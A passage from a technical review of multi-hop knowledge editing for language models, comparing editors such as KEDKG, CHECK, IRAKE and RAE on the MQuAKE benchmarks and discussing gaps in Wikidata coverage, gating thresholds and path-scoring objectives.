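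On another 34.2% of questions in the one-case setting, the model was right but the query returned nothing, so the graph gave no answer to at least a third of all questions. Chen and colleagues explain that a wrongly extracted relation chain may match no path in the graph, but they don't distinguish these failures from those caused by facts missing in Wikidata.

MQuAKE-T offers the best evidence that unedited facts belong in the graph. In one example, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-J the new fact that Bongbong Marcos heads the Philippine government and asked who heads the government of Joey de Leon's country. GPT-J answered Benigno Aquino III. It should have known de Leon's citizenship, because the benchmark excludes unedited facts that GPT-J can't recall, but it apparently failed to connect this fact with the edit. The graph makes that connection explicit. With one case in memory, GPT-J by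 itself answered 32.3% of MQuAKE-T cases correctly, compared with 80.2% for the graph. Vicuna by itself scored 96.9%, well above its graph-only score of 73.6%. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the model, and current models are far better than GPT-J at combining two facts in a prompt.

There is some doubt about what the graph-only scores measure, because they don't change at all as the memory grows. In a real merged graph, one case's edit can alter a fact that another case needs unchanged. The 3,000-case set contained such conflicts until a September 2024 revision fixed them, so accuracy should have fallen somewhat. Chen and colleagues write that the correctness of a graph answer depends on extracting the edited triples and the relation chain correctly. When the chain was wrong, they searched Wikidata online to see whether it would still lead to an entity. This suggests that they counted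 an answer as correct whenever the chain and triples were correct, without running the query on a fully edited graph. If so, neither a conflicting edit nor a missing unedited fact could lower the score.

### How much Wikidata leaves out

Missing facts matter more as chains get longer. Suppose the graph contains each unedited fact with probability $c$, independently of the others. A chain with $u$ unedited facts is then complete with probability $c^u$. A four-hop question with one edit needs three unedited facts, so 90% coverage would leave 73% of such chains complete, and 70% coverage would leave 34%.

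Coverage is much worse for obscure entities. In *Open Knowledge Enrichment for Long-tail Entities*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2020) call knowledge bases "overwhelmingly incomplete" on less popular entities, and note that the missing facts often exist elsewhere on the web. *Demand-Weighted Completeness Prediction for a Knowledge Base* (2018) cites earlier studies in which 69% to 99% of entities in popular knowledge bases lacked at least one relation that other entities in their class had. In 2016, Wikidata recorded a father for only 2% of the people in it. According to *Survey on English Entity Linking on Wikidata* (2021), Wikidata averaged 12.5 facts per entity in March 2020, less than half the figure for DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia.

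These figures are old, and they don't directly measure coverage for an editor. A missing record of someone's father matters only if a question requires that fact. A graph could lack most facts about most people and still answer nearly every question about heads of state. *Demand-Weighted Completeness Prediction for a Knowledge Base* therefore proposes measuring completeness by the facts that users query, which is close to the measure an editor needs.

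Measuring completeness is difficult in any case, because nobody has a full list of the true facts. Recoin, a tool for Wikidata, compares an entity with similar ones. As Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026), in *SQuIREL*, describe it, the tool finds the five properties that are most common among similar entities but missing from this one. If $f_1, \dots, f_5$ are the shares of similar entities that have these properties, the entity's completeness is

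$$1 - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} f_i.$$

If a novelist's entry lacks five properties that on average 70% of novelists have, its completeness is 30%. This measure compares entries only with others of the same class, so if Wikidata describes a whole class poorly, its entries will still look complete.

Nwachukwu and colleagues measure a related property of Wikidata entries, which they call richness. Their scores cover how specific an entry's values are, how many qualifiers and references its statements have, how many other entries link to it, how many outside databases identify it, and how many languages describe it. When they compared oil paintings, 48% of the Brazilian entries but none of the French ones fell into a group of low-richness stubs. A stub can still contain the one edge that a question needs, so richness doesn't measure missing facts. But the difference shows that coverage measured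 on French paintings may be a poor guide to coverage of Brazilian ones. The gap may reflect the availability of outside sources as well as the interests of Wikidata's volunteers.

### Why MQuAKE hides the problem

*MQuAKE* removes almost all of this unevenness. It samples its chains from a subset of Wikidata limited to 37 common relations, chosen by hand, and the 20% of entities with the most hyperlinks in Wikipedia. After inserting a counterfactual edit, it checks that the chain can still continue to a new answer. Every unedited fact that a question needs was therefore in Wikidata when the benchmark was built, so an editor that uses Wikidata as its base has complete coverage, apart from changes to Wikidata since then.

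MQuAKE-T is an even more circular test. Its edits are differences between copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. Chen and colleagues used live Wikidata for their 2024 paper, so their base graph should already have contained most of the new facts before GMeLLo wrote any edits into it. A high score on MQuAKE-T shows that GMeLLo can translate questions into queries, but is weak evidence that it can update a graph.

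MQuAKE also favours editors whose graph contains only edits. It excludes every chain with an unedited fact that GPT-J couldn't recall when asked about it separately, so an editor running on GPT-J rarely meets a gap in the model's knowledge. Vicuna has more gaps, and before any editing it recalled every fact in the chain for only 62.4% of cases. Both designs have better access to unedited facts on MQuAKE than they would on questions about a regional politician or a small company.

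Shi and colleagues found that RAE scored lower on Popular, a dataset with 274 counterfactual edits and only two-hop questions, than on MQuAKE-CF. With all edits in memory and GPT-J as the language model, it scored 49.6% on Popular and 69.3% on MQuAKE-CF. With Vicuna, the scores were 36.1% and 67.2%. Popular's shorter chains and smaller memory should have made the task easier. Gaps in the graph could account for part of the difference, but the two datasets also differ in their relations and question wording.

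### When researchers delete facts from the graph

Research on ordinary question answering tests the effect of missing facts more directly. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) uses questions with a known correct path through Freebase, an older public knowledge graph, and randomly deletes some of the triples on that path. After the deletions, methods that translate a question into a formal query fail almost completely. GMeLLo's graph half works this way, so it would presumably fail too.

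More flexible methods lose less accuracy when triples are missing. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) repeated the deletions with recent models on two question sets, WebQSP and the more complex CWQ. One method they tested was ToG, in which a language model explores the graph edge by edge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-5.5 before and after they removed 40% of the triples needed for the answers.

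| Method | WebQSP, complete | WebQSP, 40% removed | CWQ, complete | CWQ, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 without a graph | 79.1 | 79.1 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| ToG | 86.2 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| XoG | 87.3 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 75.9 |

With the incomplete graph, ToG did no better than GPT-5.5 alone. The questions concern facts that a model could have learned in training, so the comparison favors the model alone more than a test on new edits would. The comparison is still fair for the unedited hops of a chain, and it suggests that on those hops a merged graph with many gaps may add little to what a strong model learned in training.

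XoG, El Khatib and Difallah's own method, predicts the missing edge from the rest of the graph. It first finds which relations are common for entities of the same type. Then it ranks possible objects with embeddings trained on the graph's remaining triples, and the language model chooses among them. For Dawkins, it could propose a citizenship edge because most people in Wikidata have one, then rank countries using his other edges. The ranking might still put Kenya first because he was born there.

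On a benchmark based on Wikidata, XoG's F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.52 when facts were missing, while StructGPT, which reads facts from the graph without predicting any, fell from 0.81 to 0.40. The benchmark removes only triples that a rule can derive from others, which should favor a method that predicts edges, as XoG does. El Khatib and Difallah caution that artificial deletions may not resemble real gaps, which cluster in particular classes and among obscure entities.

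The position of a missing fact also matters. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed different kinds of edges from the graph supplied with each question. Removing edges near the answer did the most damage, while removing edges around the entity named in the question often made no difference and sometimes helped. One likely reason is that a language model can pick the answer from the remaining edges without a complete path. A formal query needs a complete path, so for GMeLLo, losing Dawkins's citizenship in the middle of the chain is as serious as losing the capital at the end.

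*Generate-on-Graph* has the language model supply missing triples, which is simpler than predicting them from the graph. When 40% of the needed triples were removed, its accuracy with GPT-4 on WebQSP fell by 4.1 points, compared with 8.5 for ToG. On CWQ, both lost almost 15 points. The model can help only where it knows the missing fact, and language models recall facts least reliably for obscure entities, where Wikidata also has the most gaps.

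## Turning a question into a path and deciding when to use an edit

Even when every fact in the Misery chain is available, either in the graph or in the model's memory, the editor still has to work out that the question asks for an author, then a citizenship, then a capital. At each hop it also has to choose between an edit and the model's own answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) treats these as separate tasks. Planning the path means finding the list of relations $[r_1, \dots, r_n]$ that the question asks for. Injecting the knowledge means supplying the right object $o_k$ for each subject and relation $(s_k, r_k)$. The editor can fail at either task, by using an outdated fact on a correct path or by planning a path that never leads it to look up the right edit.

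GMeLLo plans by translating the question into relations from a fixed list. KEDKG instead splits the question into sub-questions in ordinary language, a method known as question decomposition.

### Splitting the question in one step

MeLLo and PokeMQA prompt the model that answers the question to split it as well, one sub-question at a time. KEDKG uses a separate model for the splitting, a copy of Llama 2-7B that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned for this purpose. It writes all the sub-questions at once. Since the answers to the earlier ones are still unknown, it puts the marker [ENT] where each answer will go. For the Misery question, a correct split would be:

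1. Who is the author of Misery?
2. What is the country of citizenship of [ENT]?
3. What is the capital city of [ENT]?

When KEDKG answers one sub-question, it replaces the marker in the next with that answer. Lu and colleagues argue that this makes splitting the question easier, because the model doesn't have to follow a growing record of retrieved facts and intermediate answers. However, the format can only express a single chain. A question that compared the capitals of two authors' countries would need two chains and some way to join them, and MQuAKE has no questions of this kind.

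The training examples come from MQuAKE-CF, the larger set of 9,218 counterfactual cases. Each example pairs a multi-hop question with the benchmark's own single-hop questions, with the marker in place of the later subjects. Lu and colleagues removed every case that shared a subject and relation with the test sets, so the test facts are new to the model, although the relations and question style are not.

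### The detectors and the gate

KEDKG answers each sub-question $q_i$ as follows:

1. REBEL, the model that also extracts triples from the edits, lists the names in the sub-question that could be its subject.
2. An entity detector, $g_\phi(q_i, k)$, estimates the probability that each candidate $k$ is the subject. KEDKG takes the most probable one, $s$, and looks for its node in the graph.
3. If the node exists, a relation detector, $g_\psi(q_i, r)$, estimates for each relation $r$ on the node's edges the probability that the sub-question asks about it.
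4. If the best of these scores, $p$, is above a threshold $\alpha$, KEDKG puts the object of that edge, $o^*$, in the prompt and the language model words the answer. Otherwise the language model answers from its own knowledge.

Written as a formula, with $G$ for the graph and LM for the language model, the gate is

$$
a_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{LM}(q_i, o^*) & \text{if } s \in G \text{ and } p > \alpha, \\ \mathrm{LM}(q_i) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}
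\qquad \alpha = 0.5.
$$

Both detectors are fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT, a small text classifier. Lu and colleagues trained them on pairs from MQuAKE-CF, each labelled by whether the name or relation belonged to the sub-question.

In a graph made only of edits, most nodes have very few edges, so the relation detector must often reject edges. In the Misery example, the node for Richard Dawkins has a single edge, "notable work", which REBEL added. When the sub-question is about his citizenship, the detector has to score that edge below 0.5 so that the model can answer "the United Kingdom". Otherwise, KEDKG would give the model a novel as his country of citizenship.

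Lu and colleagues trace their football example through the whole procedure. The question is which continent the sport associated with Watford F.C., an English football club, comes from. The two edits change the sport's country of origin to Brazil and Brazil's continent to Africa.

| Sub-question, with the marker filled in | What KEDKG finds in the graph | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport is Watford F.C. associated with? | no node for Watford F.C. | Association Football (Soccer), from the model |
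| Which country was Association Football (Soccer) created in? | edge "country of origin" | Brazil, from the edit |
| Which continent is Brazil located in? | edge "continent", alongside an unrelated edge "sport" | Africa, from the edit |

Neither edit mentions Watford, so the question depends on both of them through bridge entities, and KEDKG finds both. After finding the first, it writes "Brazil" into a new sub-question and does another lookup, rather than following the graph from football to Brazil to Africa. The graph serves as a lookup table keyed by subject and relation. A flat memory would have a good chance of finding the same edits if it received the same sub-questions, because each one names its subject. The graph shortens the list of candidates, since KEDKG compares each sub-question only with edits about one subject.

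The gate's weakness is that it falls back to the old answer whenever a match fails, whether the error comes from the detector or the linker. Deng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, criticise this fallback because an uncertain match to an edited entity doesn't mean that the edit is irrelevant. Their editor, CAPE-KG, does more to find the edit before falling back.

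The exact threshold seems to matter little. With Llama 2-7B and one case in memory, Lu and colleagues measured an M-Acc of 64.24% at a threshold of 0.1, 66.80% at 0.5 and 64.80% at 0.9. Accuracy drops when the threshold is low enough to accept wrong edits or high enough to reject correct ones, but both effects are small in this setting. They might be larger with thousands of edits in memory, when nodes have more edges and more of a question's entities have nodes.

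*TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) sets its gate's threshold with a statistical bound instead of a fixed value. The bound applies to selective risk, the error rate among the cases the gate accepts. One tests the gate on labelled examples, counts the errors among those it accepts, and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. For example, if none of 100 accepted examples were wrong, the upper limit at 95% confidence would be about 3%. This gives users a stated level of reliability, provided later questions resemble the labelled examples. However, it doesn't limit missed edits. A gate could meet a strict target by rejecting nearly everything, and each rejected edit could leave an old answer in the chain.

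### What KEDKG's scores owe to the graph

The table compares KEDKG with PokeMQA, which uses a flat memory. The scores are percentages on MQuAKE-CF-3K. Lu and colleagues took PokeMQA's scores from the paper by Gu and colleagues.

| Language model | Cases in memory | PokeMQA, M-Acc | PokeMQA, H-Acc | KEDKG, M-Acc | KEDKG, H-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 1 | 44.13 | 30.60 | 66.80 | 63.67 |
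| Llama 2-7B | 3,000 | 32.83 | 23.87 | 48.30 | 43.90 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1 | 67.27 | 56.37 | 68.00 | 65.33 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 3,000 | 45.87 | 39.77 | 49.10 | 43.17 |

With Llama 2-7B, KEDKG outperforms the other methods by a wide margin, especially on long questions. With one case in memory, its M-Acc on four-hop questions was above 50%, while every other method stayed below 25%. Its M-Acc and H-Acc are also close, so it rarely reaches a right answer by a wrong path.

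The scores suggest that KEDKG's lead comes from something other than the graph. A graph should help most when the memory is full and similar edits crowd a flat search. But KEDKG's lead with Llama 2-7B is largest, at 22.7 points of M-Acc, with one case in memory, when there are at most four edits to search. With all 3,000 cases in memory, the lead shrinks to 15.5 points. Conflicts between cases explain some of KEDKG's losses at that size, but they can't explain its larger lead with a single case.

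The GPT-3.5 results suggest a better explanation, which is that most of KEDKG's advantage with Llama 2-7B comes from splitting questions well where an untrained seven-billion-parameter model splits them badly. When GPT-3.5 replaces Llama 2-7B, PokeMQA's M-Acc with one case rises from 44.13% to 67.27%, while KEDKG's rises only from 66.80% to 68.00%. PokeMQA relies on the language model to split the question, so a stronger model improves the splitting, whereas KEDKG uses the same fine-tuned splitter whichever model answers. Lu and colleagues also give the trained splitter much of the credit for the small gap between M-Acc and H-Acc and for the results on long questions. With GPT-3.5, KEDKG still leads by nine points in H-Acc with one case, but by only 3.4 points with the full memory.

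On MQuAKE-T with Llama 2-7B, PokeMQA has a higher M-Acc than KEDKG, scoring 75.43% against 73.13% with one case in memory and 74.36% against 71.15% with all cases. KEDKG has the higher H-Acc, by 8.6 and 6.5 points respectively.

Lu and colleagues also tested the detectors by replacing each in turn with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a general-purpose embedding model that compares texts by similarity. These are the M-Acc scores with Llama 2-7B on MQuAKE-CF-3K, in per cent.

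| Version of KEDKG | 1 case in memory | 3,000 cases in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained detectors | 66.80 | 48.30 |
| Similarity model in place of the entity detector | 35.23 | 23.10 |
| Similarity model in place of the relation detector | 20.03 | 16.80 |

Without its trained relation detector, KEDKG does worse than MeLLo, which scored 33.57% and 17.33% in the same settings with a flat memory and no trained parts beyond its retriever. Storing edits in a graph is thus of little use if the editor can't tell which edge a sub-question refers to. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the many ways a relation can be worded. For example, "Where did hockey originate?" has no word in common with the label "country of origin". The fixed threshold of 0.5 may have added to the drop, because a similarity score isn't a probability and may need a different cut-off. Lu and colleagues don't report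 a separate threshold for this test.

Deng and colleagues found a similar dependence in CAPE-KG, which uses KEDKG's detectors. Disabling CAPE-KG's retrieval module lowered M-Acc with one case from 79.78% to 53.33%. Disabling either of the modules that build and update its graph lowered it much less.

These ablations show that KEDKG needs trained matching, but they don't show what the graph adds. PokeMQA's scope detector is also a pair of DistilBERT classifiers trained on edits from MQuAKE-CF. The clearest difference in training is that KEDKG's splitter is trained, while PokeMQA's is only prompted. An experiment to isolate the graph's effect would keep KEDKG's splitter and a trained detector, but store the edits as a flat list and compare each sub-question with all of them. Lu and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

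### How errors multiply along the chain

Even accurate components can produce poor results on long questions, because a single mistake is usually enough to spoil the final answer. Suppose that entity linking and relation matching each succeed 95% of the time, independently of each other and of what happened at earlier hops. A hop then succeeds with probability $0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90$, and a chain of $n$ hops with probability

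$$
(0.95 \times 0.95)^n .
$$

This gives 81% for two hops, 74% for three and 66% for four. Real errors aren't fully independent, because a model that words a relation oddly may do so at several hops, concentrating the failures in fewer chains.

The calculation also depends on how the editor uses its graph. KEDKG links every intermediate answer to the graph anew, so it risks a linking error at each hop. An editor that moves from node to node links only the entity in the question. With the same 95% rates, it would complete a four-hop chain with probability $0.95 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.77$. Skipping three rounds of linking would let it complete about 11 more chains in every hundred. Linking at every hop loses this advantage but lets KEDKG cross gaps in the graph.

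In KEDKG too, a missed link doesn't matter if no edit concerns the hop, because the model would have answered that hop anyway. The danger on unedited hops is that the relation detector accepts an edge unrelated to the sub-question.

KEDKG's scores can be used to estimate a rough success rate per hop. If every hop succeeds independently with the same probability $q$, H-Acc on the equal mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions in MQuAKE-CF-3K should be $(q^2 + q^3 + q^4)/3$. With Llama 2-7B and one case in memory, the H-Acc of 63.67% implies that about 86% of hops succeed. With all 3,000 cases in memory, the H-Acc of 43.90% implies about 75%. The rates for a single phrasing must be lower if Lu and colleagues used the usual scoring, which gives each case three tries.

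By contrast, Lu and colleagues report that both detectors exceeded 99% on held-out examples from MQuAKE-CF. If each were right 99% of the time in use, both would still be right at every hop in 92% of four-hop chains. The remaining failures must come from errors this validation doesn't cover, such as badly split questions, names REBEL fails to list, links to the wrong node and facts the model recalls wrongly. The detectors may also do worse on real sub-questions than on the validation examples, which resemble their training data. Improving the detectors on those examples would therefore help very little.

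### Sub-questions that don't fit the edit

Edit skipping, in which a sub-question is coarser or finer than the stored edit, is a planning error that neither linking nor relation matching can correct. Suppose KEDKG's splitter produces a sub-question about who the First Lady of the United States is, but the edit concerns the president. KEDKG will find the right node, but the relation detector should reject its edge for the president because the sub-question isn't about who is president. The model then answers with the old president's wife, even though linking and relation detection both worked correctly.

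KEDKG's training protects it from much of this on MQuAKE. Its splitter learned from the benchmark's own single-hop questions, each of which corresponds to one Wikidata relation. The edits in the test have the same form, so the splitter has in effect learned to break questions down to the same level of detail as the edits. An organisation whose edits followed a different pattern would need new training examples. Liu and colleagues left KEDKG out of their comparison for a related reason. They didn't want to compare a method that has a fine-tuned splitter with methods that only use prompts.

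Their editor, IRAKE, instead fits the sub-questions to the edits in memory, using a retrieved edit's single-hop question as a guide. The guide leaves out the edited fact because a false fact can distract the model. For example, if an edit makes the Italian town of Angri the capital of the United Kingdom, a model shown that fact might produce a sub-question about whether Angri is really the capital. Guiding LLaMa-3-8B with facts instead of questions lowered M-Acc from 55.24% to 50.20%, which was still better than no guidance from edits. This test used all the edits of MQuAKE-2002, the subset without conflicting edits.

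Such doubts may also explain why choosing edits better doesn't always produce better answers. GPT-4o-mini selected 62.64% of the needed edits as guides and LLaMa-3-8B selected 55.83%, but GPT-4o-mini's M-Acc was more than eight points lower. Liu and colleagues counted 335 expressions of doubt in GPT-4o-mini's output and 279 in LLaMa's. This is weak evidence that doubt caused the lower score, because the comparison included only three models. Deliberately false edits would also raise more doubt than most real news.

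Retrieving more edits also has a drawback. The next table shows the results, in per cent, when Liu and colleagues changed the number of edits the model could choose from.

| Edits retrieved as possible guides | Needed edits among them | Correct choice of guide | M-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.69 | 86.32 | 51.09 |
| 3 | 58.17 | 83.28 | 55.24 |
| 5 | 67.47 | 75.89 | 54.02 |

With five edits, the right guide is available more often, but the model also chooses badly more often. IRAKE faces the usual difficulty with similarity search because it has to find a relevant edit before it has worked out the chain.

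The guidance also helps where the indirect-dependence failure is most likely. On 411 four-hop cases with an edit in the middle of the chain, it raised IRAKE's accuracy from 33.09% to 43.79% and the share of needed edits that IRAKE found from 47.64% to 56.71%, though IRAKE still missed more than two-fifths of them.

IRAKE takes a second kind of guidance from a library of 500 solved cases from the training set. If a stored question is similar enough to the new one, IRAKE adds its complete solution to the prompt. M-Acc was 51.59% without a solved case, 52.60% with a random one and 55.24% with the most similar one, so similarity accounts for most of the gain. This brings back some reliance on the benchmark's training data, although the language model stays unchanged. With these extra steps, IRAKE took 14.6 seconds per case on average, compared with 5.4 for PokeMQA, and used about three times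 as many input tokens per model call.

### Checking the types of a chain before following it

A split can also contain the right relations in the wrong order. Simon and Ewetz, in *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), look for such mistakes by type checking, much as a compiler rejects a program that passes text to a function that takes a number. Their editor, CHECK, treats a relation as a function whose input and output are each a person, a place or a thing. "Author" takes a thing and returns a person, "country of citizenship" takes a person and returns a place, and "capital" takes a place and returns a place.

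CHECK prompts the language model to extract the chain of relations from the question. It then counts the points at which the output of one relation doesn't match the input of the next. For a chain of $n$ relations in the order of use, the alignment penalty is

$$
A = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} m_i, \qquad
m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T^{\text{out}}_i = T^{\text{in}}_{i+1}, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}
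$$

where $T^{\text{in}}_i$ and $T^{\text{out}}_i$ are the input and output types of relation $i$. Suppose the model returns the Misery chain as author, capital, country of citizenship. "Author" returns a person but "capital" needs a place, and "capital" returns a place but "country of citizenship" needs a person, so $A = 2$.

When the penalty isn't zero, CHECK tries every order of the same relations. If several orders have no mismatch, it keeps the one that moves the fewest relations from their original positions. For Misery, only the order "author, country of citizenship, capital" works. If no order works, CHECK prompts the model again, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 to make the output more varied. If every attempt fails, it uses the chain with the lowest penalty.

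Simon and Ewetz labelled the types by hand for each relation that occurs in the edits, because language models struggled when a relation could have several types. CHECK then assigns each relation in a question the types of the most similar labelled relation. Labelling by hand is practical for MQuAKE's few dozen relations, but a person has to label each new kind of edit.

With only three broad types, the check misses many errors. It can't detect when the model confuses a country's head of state with its head of government, since both relations take a place and return a person. It also misses edit skipping. "First Lady of" returns a person and "place of birth" takes one, so the types still match when the chain leaves out the president. A chain can also stop too soon. If the model drops "capital" from the Misery chain, the remaining types still match and the answer is the United Kingdom. In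 an appendix to the preprint, Simon and Ewetz report that chains with too few relations became more common as questions got longer. They suspect the prompt is the cause, because two of its four examples have only two hops.

Once it has a chain, CHECK looks up each hop in a store of triples. It links the current entity and, if any edits have that subject, compares the hop only with those. If none do, it searches all the edits, in case the linker made a mistake. It compares embeddings of the subject and relation in the hop and in the edit, and uses the edit if their similarity is above 0.8. Otherwise, the model answers the hop. Unlike KEDKG, CHECK can still find an edit after linking fails, but it may accept one about a different entity with a similar name.

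The value of 0.8 came from a trial on the first 100 cases of MQuAKE-CF-3K, which are also part of the test. Accuracy was highest between 0.75 and 0.85 and fell steeply at 0.90 and above. KEDKG's trained relation detector worked well over a wider range, although its scores are on a different scale.

Here are the results with Vicuna-7B, in per cent. The per-case score is the usual one, and the per-question score counts each of a case's three phrasings separately. MQuAKE-Hard has 429 four-hop cases with four edits each.

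| Test set | PokeMQA, per case | PokeMQA, per question | CHECK, per case | CHECK, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF-3K | 30.97 | 18.18 | 47.57 | 30.93 |
| MQuAKE-2002 | 40.51 | 25.66 | 63.74 | 41.99 |
| MQuAKE-Hard | 30.77 | 15.70 | 48.72 | 29.68 |
| MQuAKE-T | 68.68 | 48.11 | 81.64 | 55.84 |

CHECK scores highest on every set, as it also did with GPT-J and Falcon-7B, two other small open models. The per-question scores reflect what a user would experience better than the usual scores do. A user who asks a question once, with one wording, would get a right answer from CHECK on fewer than a third of the MQuAKE-CF-3K questions.

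Simon and Ewetz report no run without type checking, so we don't know how much of the lead comes from it. According to the appendix, most chains needed no second prompt, whatever the number of hops. Chains that CHECK obtained at higher temperatures led to fewer correct answers, though some succeeded. Re-prompting can therefore account for only a modest part of the lead. Reordering and the short chain of relations may each have contributed more. A small model can write such a chain more easily than PokeMQA's running dialogue of sub-questions and answers.

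CHECK's scores are also close to KEDKG's. With Vicuna-7B and all edits in memory, KEDKG's M-Acc was 51.10% on MQuAKE-CF-3K and 74.68% on MQuAKE-T. Simon and Ewetz don't state their edit batch size, but their PokeMQA score on MQuAKE-CF-3K is within a point of the one Gu and colleagues measured with all edits in memory, so the settings are probably the same. CHECK comes within four points of KEDKG on one test and beats it by seven on the other, without using a fine-tuned splitter or following edges between edits. However, CHECK starts from finished triples, so it avoids KEDKG's extraction errors.

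## Choosing the next fact with a language model's probabilities

KEDKG and CHECK first turn the question into a plan and then look for facts that fit it. RAE (retrieval-augmented editing), the editor that Shi and colleagues built around the Misery example, starts from the facts instead, at the node for the question's entity in a graph. It uses a language model to estimate which of the edges leaving that node are needed to answer the question, then repeats this at the next node, without writing sub-questions. Shi and colleagues released RAE in March 2024 as a preprint, *Retrieval-Enhanced Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering in Language Models*, and presented a revised version that year at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management.

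Researchers had already used this kind of search for ordinary question answering. *Few-shot Multi-hop Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (2021) describes a system that extends a path by one relation at a time, turns the path into text, and uses BERT, a small text encoder, to score how closely the text matches the question. The system keeps only the best-scoring relations for the next step. This cut the number of candidate paths by more than 80% and kept accuracy competitive. RAE replaces the similarity score with a language model's probabilities and searches a graph that contains edits. It builds this graph by merging the new facts into Wikidata5m, a part of Wikidata with about five million entities.

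### How the search proceeds

RAE builds its path as follows:

1. It starts at the entity named in the question, with an empty path.
2. It lists the relations on the edges that leave the current node.
3. The language model estimates how probable each relation is, given the question and the path so far.
4. RAE divides this by the probability of the same relation given the path alone, without the question.
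5. It keeps the two best-scoring paths, drops the rest, and repeats the procedure from the last node of each until it reaches a set depth.

Keeping a fixed number of paths in this way is called beam search, and here the beam width is two. After the search, RAE removes unneeded facts from the path and puts the rest in the prompt, and the language model answers the question.

For the Misery question, the search begins at the novel's node, which has edges such as "author", "genre" and "country of origin". Because the question asks about a country, the model might slightly prefer "country of origin", which leads to the United States. A search that kept only one path would then follow the capital edge to the wrong answer, Washington, D.C. With a beam of two, the search can also keep the path through "author", which leads to Richard Dawkins's node. That node has a "country of citizenship" edge,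 which matches the question much more closely. The search can follow it to the United Kingdom, then take the edited edge to Birmingham.

The merged graph already contains the edits, so RAE needs no gate at each hop, and it links only the name in the question to the graph.

The graph also sets the size of each step, which helps prevent edit skipping. If the graph has no edge from the United States to its First Lady, RAE has to follow a "head of state" edge to the president and then a "spouse" edge to her, so its path includes any edit about who is president. The difficult part is then the scoring, because the model must give a high probability to the "head of state" edge when the question mentions only a First Lady. But recognising the right edge in a list of existing ones is easier than writing a sub-question that matches an edit the model hasn't seen.

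The method needs a model's probabilities for particular words, which companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide. An open model could do the search and pass the finished chain to a closed one. The search can also require many probability estimates. If every node had 50 relations, a six-step search that keeps two paths would score 550 relations twice, once with the question and once without it. An editor could store the scores made without the question, since they stay the same for every question that follows the same path.

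### Where the ratio comes from

Let $G_n$ be a path of $n$ facts $(h_i, r_i, t_i)$, with $t_i = h_{i+1}$, and let $q$ be the question. The probability of the path given the question is a product over its parts:

$$
p(G_n \mid q) = p(h_1 \mid q) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid q, G_{i-1}, h_i)\; p(t_i \mid q, G_{i-1}, h_i, r_i).
$$

RAE assumes that the starting entity is known, so $p(h_1 \mid q) = 1$, and that a subject and a relation determine the object, so $p(t_i \mid \dots) = 1$. This leaves only the probabilities of the relations, which a language model can supply.

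Choosing the path with the highest $p(G_n \mid q)$ would favour relations that are common whatever the question. Shi and colleagues instead look for the path that shares the most information with the question. The mutual information between questions $Q$ and paths $G$ is

$$
I(Q;G) = H(Q) - H(Q \mid G),
$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(Q)$ is the uncertainty about what the question is before anyone sees a path, and $H(Q \mid G)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A good path makes it easy to guess the question. Since $H(Q)$ is the same for every path, the search should make the question as probable as possible given the path. By Bayes' rule,

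$$
p(q \mid G_n) = \frac{p(G_n \mid q)\, p(q)}{p(G_n)}.
$$

The question is fixed, so $p(q)$ doesn't affect the ranking and the best path is the one with the highest ratio $p(G_n \mid q)/p(G_n)$. All the paths begin at the same entity, which adds only a constant factor to $p(G_n)$. RAE can therefore rank paths by

$$
S(G_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(r_i \mid q, G_{i-1}, h_i)}{p(r_i \mid G_{i-1}, h_i)}.
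$$

Suppose the search has followed "author" from Misery to Richard Dawkins and is comparing two of his edges. The numbers here are invented.

| Relation | Probability with the question | Probability without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| occupation | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| country of citizenship | 0.24 | 0.08 | 3.00 |

"Occupation" has the highest raw probability because text about a person often gives an occupation. But adding the question lowers that probability, while it triples the probability of "country of citizenship". If "author" had a ratio of 1.5 at the first hop, the path ending in "occupation" would score about 1.1 and the path ending in "country of citizenship" about 4.5. The division also reduces the effect of how a relation is named. A model gives a long or unusual name a low probability both with and without the question, so much of the penalty cancels out.

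However, this division can favor rare relations too much. If a relation had a probability of 0.002 with the question and 0.0001 without it, its ratio of 20 would rank it far ahead of citizenship, even though the model gives it only a 0.2% chance of being the right step. A model's estimates for rare relations are also unreliable, and dividing by a small number magnifies the error. Considering only relations above some minimum probability would limit the problem.

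### A mistake in the objective

The ratio is a sensible score, but the paper's route to it contains a mistake. The entropy that remains for one particular path $G_S$ is a sum over all possible questions:

$$
H(Q \mid G = G_S) = -\sum_{q'} p(q' \mid G_S) \log p(q' \mid G_S).
$$

Shi and colleagues get an objective for a single question by keeping only that question's term, so the search maximises $p \log p$ with $p = p(q \mid G_S)$. As $p$ increases, this expression falls until $p = 1/e$, about 0.37, and then rises.

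| Probability of the question, $p$ | $p \log p$ |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.001 |
| 0.01 | −0.046 |
| 0.10 | −0.230 |
| 0.37 | −0.368 |
| 0.90 | −0.095 |

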